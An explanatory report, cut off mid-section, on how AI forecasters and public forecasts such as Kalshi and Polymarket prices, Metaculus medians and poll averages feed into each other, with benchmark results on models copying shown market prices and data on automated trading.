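# Feedback loops between AI forecasters and public forecasts

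## Public forecasts and the feedback loop

A feedback loop between AI forecasters and public forecasts arises when each uses the other as an input. An AI forecaster is a system built on a language model that outputs a probability for a future event, such as an election result or an interest rate decision. Before answering, it often looks up what people already expect, such as the odds on a prediction market, the median guess on a forecasting site, or an average of polls. Its answer then reaches traders, forecasters and journalists, who produce the next day's odds and medians. Those numbers may partly reflect the AI forecaster's output, and the next AI forecaster to read them may treat that output as new evidence.

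Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, sells contracts on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. On 8 November 2026, its prices implied a 75% chance of a quarter-point rise at the meeting of 8–9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 75% chance of higher Fed rate band in December* (2026). Suppose that someone asks an AI forecaster that evening how likely the rise is. The system finds the 75% figure, reads some speeches by Fed officials that point towards a rise, and answers 80%. A contract costs 75 cents and pays a dollar if the rise happens, so a user who believes the forecast expects to make 5 cents on each. The user buys enough contracts to push the price to 77 cents. The next morning, a second AI forecaster finds the 77% figure, reads the same speeches, and answers 82%. The Fed has done nothing overnight, but the forecast has risen because the speeches now count twice,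 first through the price and again through the second forecaster's own adjustment.

The 75% figure is real, but the trader and the two AI forecasters are hypothetical. There is evidence, however, of an AI forecaster using market odds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecaster, the market and a group of superforecasters (people with certified records of unusually accurate forecasts) on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market. Its written rationale for the April 2026 meeting stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed two such trackers, Polymarket, which is another prediction market, and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities. The AI's forecast dipped below 90% before that September meeting while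 the market stood in the low 90s, so it was not simply copying the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and therefore has an interest in how the AI compares, but the rationales it quotes explicitly cite market sources.

The Kalshi price of a December Fed rate rise had reached 95% by 4 December (EconoTimes, *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December*, 2026). There is no sign that AI forecasters drove it there. *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week* (Saphir, 2026) reported that Fed policymakers had spent the preceding weeks signalling a rise, and that traders kept betting on one even after news that employers had shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. But it is impossible to tell from the price alone whether it rose because of Fed signals or because AI forecasters were re-reading it.

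### Market prices, crowd medians and poll averages

A public aggregate is one published number that combines many judgments. How an aggregate combines them determines who can move it.

A market price comes from an order book. Buyers post the most they will pay for a contract, sellers post the least they will accept, and the exchange matches them when the two meet. If the cheapest offers are at 76, 77 and 78 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 85% has reason to buy all of them, and the price rises until that trader runs out of money or is no longer confident enough to buy. Opinions therefore count in proportion to the money behind them. A 99-cent price doesn't show how many traders are on each side, but journalists often report prices as shares of traders. Before the Fed's January meeting, for example, Fortune (2026) wrote that 99% of traders on Kalshi predicted no change. A purchase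 moves the price less when more contracts are on offer near the current price. Volume in the December Fed contracts grew from about 4.5 million on 8 November to 40.9 million on 4 December, so a purchase big enough to shift the odds early on would probably have had little effect later.

Forecasters can contribute to a crowd median without betting money. On the forecasting site Metaculus, each participant enters a probability, and the site publishes the median, weighted towards recent entries, as the Community Prediction. If five people enter 60, 70, 72, 80 and 99%, the unweighted median is 72%, and it would stay there if the 99% were 80% instead. A single extreme forecast therefore has little effect, but a cluster can move the median. Adding four AI forecasters that all answer 80% raises it to 80%. The weighting also gives more influence to participants who update often, which is easy for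 software to do.

A poll average combines many surveys of voters, usually giving more weight to large and recent ones and often correcting for a pollster's habitual lean. A poll of 1,000 people in a close race has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, and pooling ten such polls cuts that to about 0.5. The average estimates each candidate's share of the vote. To turn that into a probability of winning, a forecaster must also judge how far poll averages tend to miss. A candidate at 52% in a two-way race, with a typical miss of 3 points, has roughly a 75% chance of winning.

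AI forecasters often get all of these from news stories, some of which contain mistakes. The headline of EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 90% chance of Fed holding rates on Dec. 9* (2026) is wrong, because the article itself gives a 90% chance of a rate rise. A system that read only the headline would start from a 90% chance of a hold, when the article's figure implies at most 10%.

### The Brier score and log-odds

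Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Before the Iowa Senate election of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports averages over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. A Republican win there would have widened the gap. These results are weaker evidence than 16 independent races would be, because the superforecasters had been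 more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and a single national swing could have favored their forecasts in all four.

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are the better scale for tracking evidence, as opposed to accuracy. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. If a speech by a Fed official is three times as likely when the rise is coming as when it is not, it multiplies the odds by 3, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds and raises the probability from 75% to 90%. Counting the same speech again would raise the probability to 96%.

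The December contract shows how different the same move looks on the two scales. The earliest price used here, from 21 October, comes from EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices favor Fed hold in October, higher range in December* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Price of a quarter-point rise | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October | 65.7% | 0.65 | |
| 8 November | 75% | 1.10 | +0.45 |
| 20 November | 90% | 2.20 | +1.10 |
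| 4 December | 95% | 2.94 | +0.75 |

The last five percentage points took more evidence than the first nine. A small change in a forecast near 100% can therefore reflect either a lot of evidence or the same evidence counted many times.

### Why aggregates work, and when they stop working

Suppose the evidence available today supports a 70% chance, and each forecaster typically misses that figure by 20 points, some too high and some too low. If the misses are independent, they partly cancel in the average, whose typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters: about 6 points for ten of them, 2 points for a hundred. Now suppose that half of each forecaster's squared error comes from something they all have in common, such as one misleading article. That half never cancels. The average of a hundred forecasters then misses by about 14 points, and the average of a million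 does no better. (Error correlation, a number from −1 to 1, expresses how far two forecasters miss together.)

People who expect prediction markets to keep improving are relying on traders' errors cancelling out. Katz, a researcher, argued in an interview with Fortune that a market with more traders "could give a more accurate forecast". That follows if the new traders bring their own information or make independent mistakes, but not if they have all consulted the same AI model.

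Metaculus has tested crowds made up entirely of AI forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, which scored bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, and much larger teams did clearly worse. The pattern recurred in the summer tournament, where a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals and a team of the ten best scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Metaculus attributes the spring result to the extra bots being less skilled. Lack of skill alone is an odd explanation, because independent errors cancel even when they are large. Adding 264 bots with independent errors would make a simple average worse only if their typical error were more than five times that of the top ten, and a median should tolerate bad entries better still. It seems more likely that the weaker bots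 tended to miss in the same direction, though the team scores are not enough to confirm this.

### Two different loops

In the Fed example, forecasts change other forecasts but not the event. A clearer case is a question such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, because trading can't change the temperature. The loop can still spread one group's error to everyone who reads its forecast. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to the Fed's rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company argues that an AI forecaster anchored to those futures would have shifted with them. Market prices would clearly pull such a forecaster towards them, but Good Judgment goes too far in calling this a structural limit, since a system can also read the Fed's own statements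 and give the market less weight.

Forecasts can also change the event. If a widely read forecast puts a high probability on a bank's failure, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Social scientists call this two-way link between beliefs and events reflexivity. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) raises this worry, arguing that predictions are often attempts to shape the future and that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make them. A rate decision may involve both loops, because a committee that dislikes surprising traders could find it harder to leave rates alone once the price of a rise has reached 95%.

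Only one of the two feedback loops shows up as error in forecasters' scores. In the first, forecasters echo one another without affecting the event. If the evidence supports 80% but the echo has pushed the published forecast to 95%, the event will still fail to happen in one such case out of five. Over many questions, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.183, so the error eventually becomes visible. In the second loop, a forecast raises the chance of its own event. This improves its score, so a good track record no longer shows that the forecaster understood anything about the world beforehand.

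### How accurate AI forecasters are now

AI forecasters were clearly worse than the best human forecasters until recently, but by late 2026 the two were close to level. The cleanest comparison is the Metaculus tournament series, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, although bots could still find market prices elsewhere on the web. The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one given to the actual outcome. Zero means a draw. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The second score means that they put about 18% less probability on the actual outcome than the professionals did. In 2026, they scored −1.25 in spring and −0.26 in summer. Wilson reports that the summer gap is far from statistically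 significant (p = 0.935).

Individual people still had an advantage. Professionals took the top four places on the combined summer leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In the spring Cup, people had finished first and second, and an AI from the start-up Preseen had finished third. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warned at the time that luck plays a heavy part in any such contest. However, the September winner was not the only AI to do well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters already held five of the top ten places on 20 August. De Neufville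 works with Preseen and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater, reported that their system equalled superforecasters on it. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extended the claim to several models. According to Harford, the best AI forecasters scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index and superforecasters 68.9, where a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always answered 50% would score 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are now answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a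 statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the team discussion that normally improves their forecasts. Some of the AI forecasters could also see market prices.

Accuracy of this order is a good reason to listen to AI forecasters, and doing so closes the feedback loop. Combining two independent forecasts gives the smallest expected error when each is weighted in inverse proportion to its squared typical error. If the crowd typically misses by 10 points, an AI forecaster that misses by 20 should get a weight of 0.2, one that misses by 10 should get 0.5, and one that misses by 5 should get 0.8. At a weight of 0.8, a ten-point mistake by the AI moves the combined forecast by eight points. Cost and time are further reasons to use AI forecasters. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks,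 and general-purpose chatbots trail the specialised AI forecasters by only about six months (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The weights above are right only if the AI's errors are independent of the crowd's. They are not independent if the AI started from the crowd's forecast, and part of the track record that earned the AI its extra weight is then due to the crowd.

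## How AI forecasters use the odds they are shown

An AI forecaster can see public odds in two ways. The people who run it can put them in the prompt, or the system can come across them while searching the web. Researchers know much more about the first case, because they choose the odds and can run the same model again without them. In the second, the odds may appear in the middle of a news story, and often nobody records that the system read them.

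### Prices in the prompt

ForecastBench uses the first route. Every two weeks it releases 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", such as whether riots in the Philippines over the coming months will exceed the past year's average. A program generates these from statistical series. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

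*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fixes its questions ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people as well as models. For each market question, it also saves that day's price or crowd median, the "shown price", which is about ten days old when the forecasts are due. Models on the Tournament leaderboard get the shown price in their prompts and may use any other tools, while models on the Baseline leaderboard get neither. The institute's own Tournament runs use simple prompts without news, so the shown price may be those models' only information about events since their training ended.

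In late 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied the market price they were shown. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the shown price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of it. The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than the other two figures. Many market questions have prices close to 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster will agree with the market, and a few dozen of those are enough to produce a high correlation. The exact matches and the small gap on typical questions are harder to explain without copying.

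Copying the shown price also produced good scores. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had the best score of any language model on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Showing the price hid much of the difference between strong and weak models. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when the models were shown the price, and by 0.036 a year when they were not.

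The benchmark's original scoring rewarded agreement with the crowd even more directly. Until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. A model that copied a mistaken crowd therefore looked accurate until the crowd forecast changed or the question resolved. They also filled in the crowd forecast for any market question a model left unanswered, so that nobody could gain an advantage by scraping the market sites.

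### What copying the price would score

How good does a model have to be before it is doing more than repeating the price? Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked this out from ForecastBench's published code. Dominus is the pseudonym of a forum writer. For market questions, the benchmark takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score that the market price earned on the same questions, using the price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster who equals the market gets zero, and a better one gets a negative number. The benchmark then converts this difference to the Brier Index:

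Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(difference from the market + 0.0769))

The 0.0769 was the market's average Brier score in August 2026. A forecaster that submitted the due-date price would have a difference of zero and score 72.26. But the price in the prompt is ten days older, and on 3,175 questions where Dominus could compare the two, it was worse by 0.0076 Brier points. That lowers the score for copying it to 70.93, which is the copier line.

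| Forecaster (market questions, August 2026) | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Shown price, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The first two rows come from a controlled comparison by ForecastBench, which runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the price and once without. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 such comparisons, typically by almost 16 points. Without it, the models did barely better than answering 50% to every question. Even when they saw the price, they scored almost three points worse than if they had repeated it, so their adjustments made it less accurate on average.

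Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. For each entry, Dominus averaged the difference between the entry's squared error and the market's, then redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much that average depended on which questions were included. An entry differs significantly from the market if the middle 95% of the redrawn averages are all on one side of zero. An entry as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so among hundreds of entries a few will pass by luck. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that on average no more than 5% of the results it accepts are false. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

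The test used the due-date price, although Dominus's headline describes the result as losing to the shown price. The due-date price reflected ten more days of news, so some of the 442 may have equalled or beaten the shown price. A rougher count suggests that most didn't, since 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored at or below 70.93.

Two entries come close to beating the market. Cassi's system did better than the due-date price by 0.0220 Brier points (p = 0.004 before correction), and the superforecaster median did better by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, although their result is based on only 57 questions. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute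 singled out because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. That ranking came from largely the same forecasts that Dominus tested, and the best of several hundred entries will usually look better than it is. Luck could also account for both results. Before correction, 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market, and if all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would pass the test for beating it by chance.

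Brier Index scores from different months are not comparable, because the market's average error is part of the formula. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had not changed, because newer questions had proved harder for the market.

### Why a forecast near the price may not be a copy

Many entries stay very close to the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 entries had a correlation with it above 0.95. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to disagree. Outside teams also don't publish their prompts, so it is unclear whether a forecast that matches the due-date price came from a model that repeated the older price it was shown, looked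 up the live price, or read the same news as the traders.

Forecasts can move towards prices that the forecaster has not been shown. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe the Bridgewater system that had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. On seven nights in August 2025 they ran it on samples of 250 open markets, leaving prices out of its prompts and blocking the websites of the largest prediction markets. Its forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 30 points without search and about 23 with it. The gap most likely narrowed because the system was reading news that had already moved the traders. Some prices probably got past the block, though, since the system could read news stories, which often quote market odds.

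Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models will look for relevant markets without being asked, which would make the distinction between their two leaderboards less clear. A direct test of copying would change only the shown price and measure how far the forecast moved with it. ForecastBench's paired runs come fairly close to this by removing the price, but they cover only the institute's own models.

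### Search with and without the price

The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents that each search the news and write a forecast. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among the forecasts and searches again to resolve them. Because language models tend to hedge towards 50%, a final formula pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. Alur and colleagues tested the system with and without search, and with and without showing it the market price, on 76 ForecastBench market questions from July 2024.

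| Brier score (lower is better) | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price on its own scored 0.096, so a model that had the price but no news did worse than the price, just as ForecastBench's own models do. Such a model has no recent information to weigh against the market price, so its best policy is to copy it. With search, the system beat the price even without seeing it, and adding the price improved its score further.

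Alur and colleagues conclude that the price can substitute for much of search, because it summarises the news. They point out that adding the price to the model without search closes 42% of the gap to the model with search. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Search improved the Brier score by 0.031 when the model had no price and by 0.028 when it had one. If the price were a good substitute for reading the news, search should have helped much less when the model had the price.

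The system's lead over the price should also be discounted somewhat, because the price shown was about ten days old, while the search tool could return news up to the day the forecasts were due. On the larger set of questions that Dominus examined, ten days of staleness worsened the price's Brier score by 0.0076, and the system's lead without seeing the price was only 0.011. The sample is also small. Superforecasters had a slightly bigger lead over the price than the full system did on the same questions, and even their lead was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). Leaks of later information into the search results are a smaller worry. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of results contained such leaks, and scoring the suspect questions as 50% guesses barely changed the average.

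### How much weight the price deserves

ForecastBench includes some markets with little trading, so Alur and colleagues also tested the system on 322 busier ones. These covered politics, economics and technology, and each had at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system made forecasts on five dates in the life of each market. The market prices scored better, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the system's 0.126. The fixed mixture that would have scored best gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and the price a weight of 0.67. It scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, but it may be too narrow because the five forecasts on each market share an outcome and so aren't independent.

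A short formula shows why the less accurate forecaster still earned a third of the weight. Let A be the AI's Brier score, M the market's, and D the average squared gap between their forecasts. The best weight for the AI is

w = ½ − (A − M) / 2D

with the rest going to the price. If the two are equally accurate, each gets half. If the AI is less accurate its weight falls, but it stays above zero as long as D is larger than A − M. On the busy markets the AI was worse by 0.015, and a weight of 0.33 implies that D was about 0.045, a typical gap of 21 points. Had the two typically differed by only 12 points, the same shortfall in accuracy would have left the AI with nothing to add. A model that copies the price has a D of zero. It may rank high on a leaderboard, but mixing its forecast with the price just gives the price back.

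On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best weights were very different, at 0.87 for the AI and 0.14 for the price. Alur and colleagues take this to mean that the price held no further information. But the AI's score in that calculation, 0.075, is the score it reached with the price in its prompt. The forecast apparently already reflected the price, so it isn't surprising that adding the price again did not help.

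Instructions also affect how well a model uses the market price. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 forecast 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would mention a particular word during its next earnings call. Given only news stories and the transcript of the company's previous call, the model scored 0.199, where lower is better. Its score improved to 0.167 when the researchers added the market price to the prompt as one more fact, and to 0.147 when they told it to start from the price and revise it in light of the evidence. The price alone scored 0.140, so even with the better instructions, the model's revisions made the forecasts worse on average.

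Mixing 70% of the price with 30% of that last forecast scored 0.139. The improvement on the price is about 0.001, small enough to be luck, but the weights are close to Bridgewater's. The price counts twice in this mixture, once in the prompt and once in the average. Suppose GPT-5.1 moves its forecast by half a point for every point the price moves. A 10-point error in the price then moves the mixture by 8.5 points, 7 directly and 1.5 through the model. The 70% weight therefore understates how much of the market's error reaches the mixture, and anyone who trades on the mixture passes that error back to the market.

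A fixed weight is also a compromise, because the model should defer to the market on some questions but not others. In the same experiment, the model and the market fell on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts. When the price was between 50 and 70%, the model was closer to the truth on 22 of 38. When the price was above 70%, it was closer on 1 of 14. The first result is close to chance, but Dominus found a similar pattern in 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, where entries did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. A price of 97% usually reflects something traders know, so a model needs specific, recent evidence to justify moving far from it.

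### The Financial Times test

It is hard for a model to add information to the market's odds on Fed decisions, because so many traders follow them. The Financial Times ran its AI system on past meetings, with controls to stop it using knowledge of the results, and the system only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

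The draw is weak evidence about the system's own ability. A forecaster that stays close to market odds, as its rationales suggest this one did, will score about as well as the market whether or not it understands the Fed. The test also had too few decisions to detect a small advantage. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so there were only about fourteen to forecast between November 2024 and mid-2026.

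Good Judgment contrasts the AI with its superforecasters, who put the chance of a Fed rate cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market stood in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, but if the true chance was 92%, a forecaster who said 100% would still have beaten the market eleven times out of twelve. A longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* page quotes the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters had beaten the futures market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were continuing to do so the following year. If so, it was possible to improve on the market price, at least in those years, but nothing in the AI's quoted rationales suggests that it had found a way to do so.

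### Forecasting or copying at the top of the leaderboard

The dispute over whether the best systems forecast or copy began in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The institute compared each system's overall ForecastBench score with the superforecasters' and calculated how often a gap that large would arise by chance if the two were equally skilled. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None was low enough to rule out equal skill. But a high p-value can also mean that there is too little data to reveal a real difference, and the institute warned that the margins of error overlapped substantially. It gave special weight to Cassi's lead on market questions, because they often require judgment about one-off events, for which looking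 up past data is less helpful.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later. It objected to the use of human forecasts from 2024 and pointed out that some market questions are easy to answer from data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also complained that the institute had not mentioned its own earlier finding about GPT-4.5, and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were doing the same thing.

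Good Judgment was right that the institute had left this open, but copying alone cannot explain the results. On market questions, a system that repeated the shown price would have scored 70.93, and one that looked up the price on the due date would have scored 72.26. Cassi's system scored 76.6. Its lead may be partly luck, but its forecasts must have differed from the price. Half of the overall score also comes from dataset questions, for which the prompt contains no market forecast. The institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on those in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on its preliminary leaderboard. The near-draw that Wilson reports from Metaculus also suggests that the bots do more than copy, since they could not see the professionals' forecasts.

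The superforecasters also saw the market price beside all 90 market questions they answered, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price was sensible for both people and AI systems. But parity between two groups that both started from the price does not show how well either would do without it, or how closely each would follow a wrong price. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint about the 2024 forecasts. To measure how much the price helps the leading systems, the institute would also have to run them without it.

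## How AI outputs enter markets, crowd forecasts and polls

An AI forecast reaches a public aggregate most directly when a program trades on it. People can also read a model's answer before trading or entering their own forecasts, and AI agents can answer the surveys that go into poll averages. Only automated trading leaves a public record, and that record rarely shows whether a trade was based on a forecast.

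### Automated trading

Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can count them. The blockchain data company Bitquery analyzed all 1.65 billion trades from September 2025 to mid-August 2026 for *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026). It classed a wallet, which is roughly a trading account, as machine-run if in any month it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically placed them less than a minute apart. The 12,685 wallets that met this test, out of 2.3 million, made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. Their monthly share of the money rose from about 16% at the start of the period to about 29% in July 2026.

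A looser definition gives a much higher figure. A Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or had made 1,000 trades in total since the start of 2025. These wallets made up 5% of all wallets and 75% of volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Some of them probably belong to people trading by hand, since an enthusiastic sports bettor could make 1,000 trades in that time. Bitquery's test, by contrast, is too strict and misses any program that stops for an hour each night.

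The automated share depends heavily on how soon the market will settle. These are Bitquery's figures:

| Time left before the market settles | Money traded | Machine-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55.3% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | $1.4 billion | 31.1% |
| An hour to a day | $16.2 billion | 26.1% |
| A day to a week | $3.5 billion | 19.3% |
| More than a week | $3.9 billion | 16.2% |

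*Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different test, in markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a fixed period. Bots made 62% of the volume in 15-minute markets and 31% in those lasting four hours or more. Speed matters much more in a 15-minute bitcoin market, where a program can react to a price change on another exchange before a person sees it, than in a market on an election or a rate decision weeks away. People ask AI forecasters longer-term questions like these, and most of the trading on them falls in the last two rows of the table.

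All these counts describe Polymarket, which now handles a small part of the trading. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) puts Kalshi's share of prediction-market volume at 76% between 20 October and 18 November 2026, against 4% for Polymarket and 11% for Polymarket's separate US exchange. Pew Research Center says it studied only Polymarket's users because Kalshi does not publish the same user-level data. Outsiders therefore don't know the automated share of the Fed contracts in the opening example, and they can't infer it from growth in total volume. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, but Radde (2026), in *Sports trading drives boom in prediction markets' trading volume*, attributes most of the increase to sports.

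### Bots with and without a forecast

Many trading bots don't forecast the events they bet on. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if the Fed raises rates costs 48 cents, and the opposite contract costs 49 cents. A bot that buys both spends 97 cents and is guaranteed a dollar. A less obvious version uses two related markets. If the market prices a candidate's chance of winning the presidency at 40% and their party's chance at 38%, a bot can buy "yes" on the party for 38 cents and "no" on the candidate for 60 cents. At least one of the two must pay out, so the bot spends 98 cents and gets back at least a dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made $40 million from these two kinds of arbitrage on Polymarket.

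Market makers are another large group. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. Della Vedova, a finance researcher, found that bots did not predict outcomes better than other traders. Ordinary traders picked the right side more often but lost money because they bought late and at worse prices.

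Arbitrage bots can still spread an AI forecast. If a forecasting system buys the party contract and pushes it up by five cents, the bots will bid up related contracts until the prices are consistent again. Someone who looks at several markets may take their agreement as confirmation, although one trader's forecast moved all the prices.

A bot that trades on a forecast can set its stake using the Kelly criterion, a standard rule that stakes the fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of its money on a contract priced at p, where q is the forecast. At a price of 75% and a forecast of 80%, a bot with $10,000 stakes 0.05/0.25 of its money, or $2,000. If it first moves its forecast two-thirds of the way to the price, which was the best mixture of forecast and price on the busy markets that Alur and colleagues tested, the stake falls to about $670. The bot's influence on the price therefore depends on its bankroll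 and on how far it moves its forecast toward the price, neither of which is public.

AI bots already trade on prediction markets. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), from an anti-corruption research group, reports a surge in AI trading bots that forecast outcomes from news and market signals. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes Polystrat, an AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its human user. According to *Kalshi Logs 72% Of Weekly Prediction Market Volume Heading Into May*, the platform Prophet began live trading in April 2026 with an algorithm that takes the other side of users' bets with real money. On Manifold, where people bet play money, an AI forecaster can move a price without risking anything of value.

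Estimates of how much of the money belongs to such bots are guesswork. Bitquery's 16% for markets more than a week from settling comes to about $630 million. That figure includes arbitrage and market making, but it isn't an upper limit, because a system that reads the news each morning and places one order would fail Bitquery's test and count as a person. The available tests are much better at finding the bots that matter least to the feedback loop than those that matter most.

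AI agents are also reaching ordinary investors. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a product that the investing app Public built with Kalshi and announced in September 2026. The user tells an AI agent what to do, and the agent turns the request into fixed rules, such as buying a contract when its odds reach a certain level. Once the user approves the rules, they run as ordinary code, and the agent cannot trade outside them.

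The AI in Public's product translates the user's instruction and need not forecast anything. A model's opinion would influence the instruction itself if the user had first asked a chatbot what the odds should be. The product could also strengthen the feedback loop, because users can set it to trade shares when the odds on Kalshi change. A rise in the price of a Fed contract could trigger sales of shares, and an AI forecaster might treat the falling share prices as new evidence about interest rates. Nobody has shown that this happens, and it would require many users with similar rules.

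### People who consult a model

People follow advice from a language model when they are shown it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six questions with the help of a language model. One group's assistant followed the practices of superforecasters, another's was deliberately overconfident, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities. The first two assistants each improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. The study found no consistent loss of diversity in the forecasts, though six questions are too few to settle that. The models are now out of date, but the experiment showed that even an assistant built to give poor advice could shift what people forecast.

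It is harder to establish whether this has changed a real crowd forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for the influence of language models in the Metaculus Community Prediction. Few members of the public could consult a language model before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so Spiro compared forecasts from before and after the launch. Spiro found 179 yes-or-no questions published before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023, and for each one calculated the shift from the last crowd forecast before 1 November 2022 to the first one after 1 February 2023.

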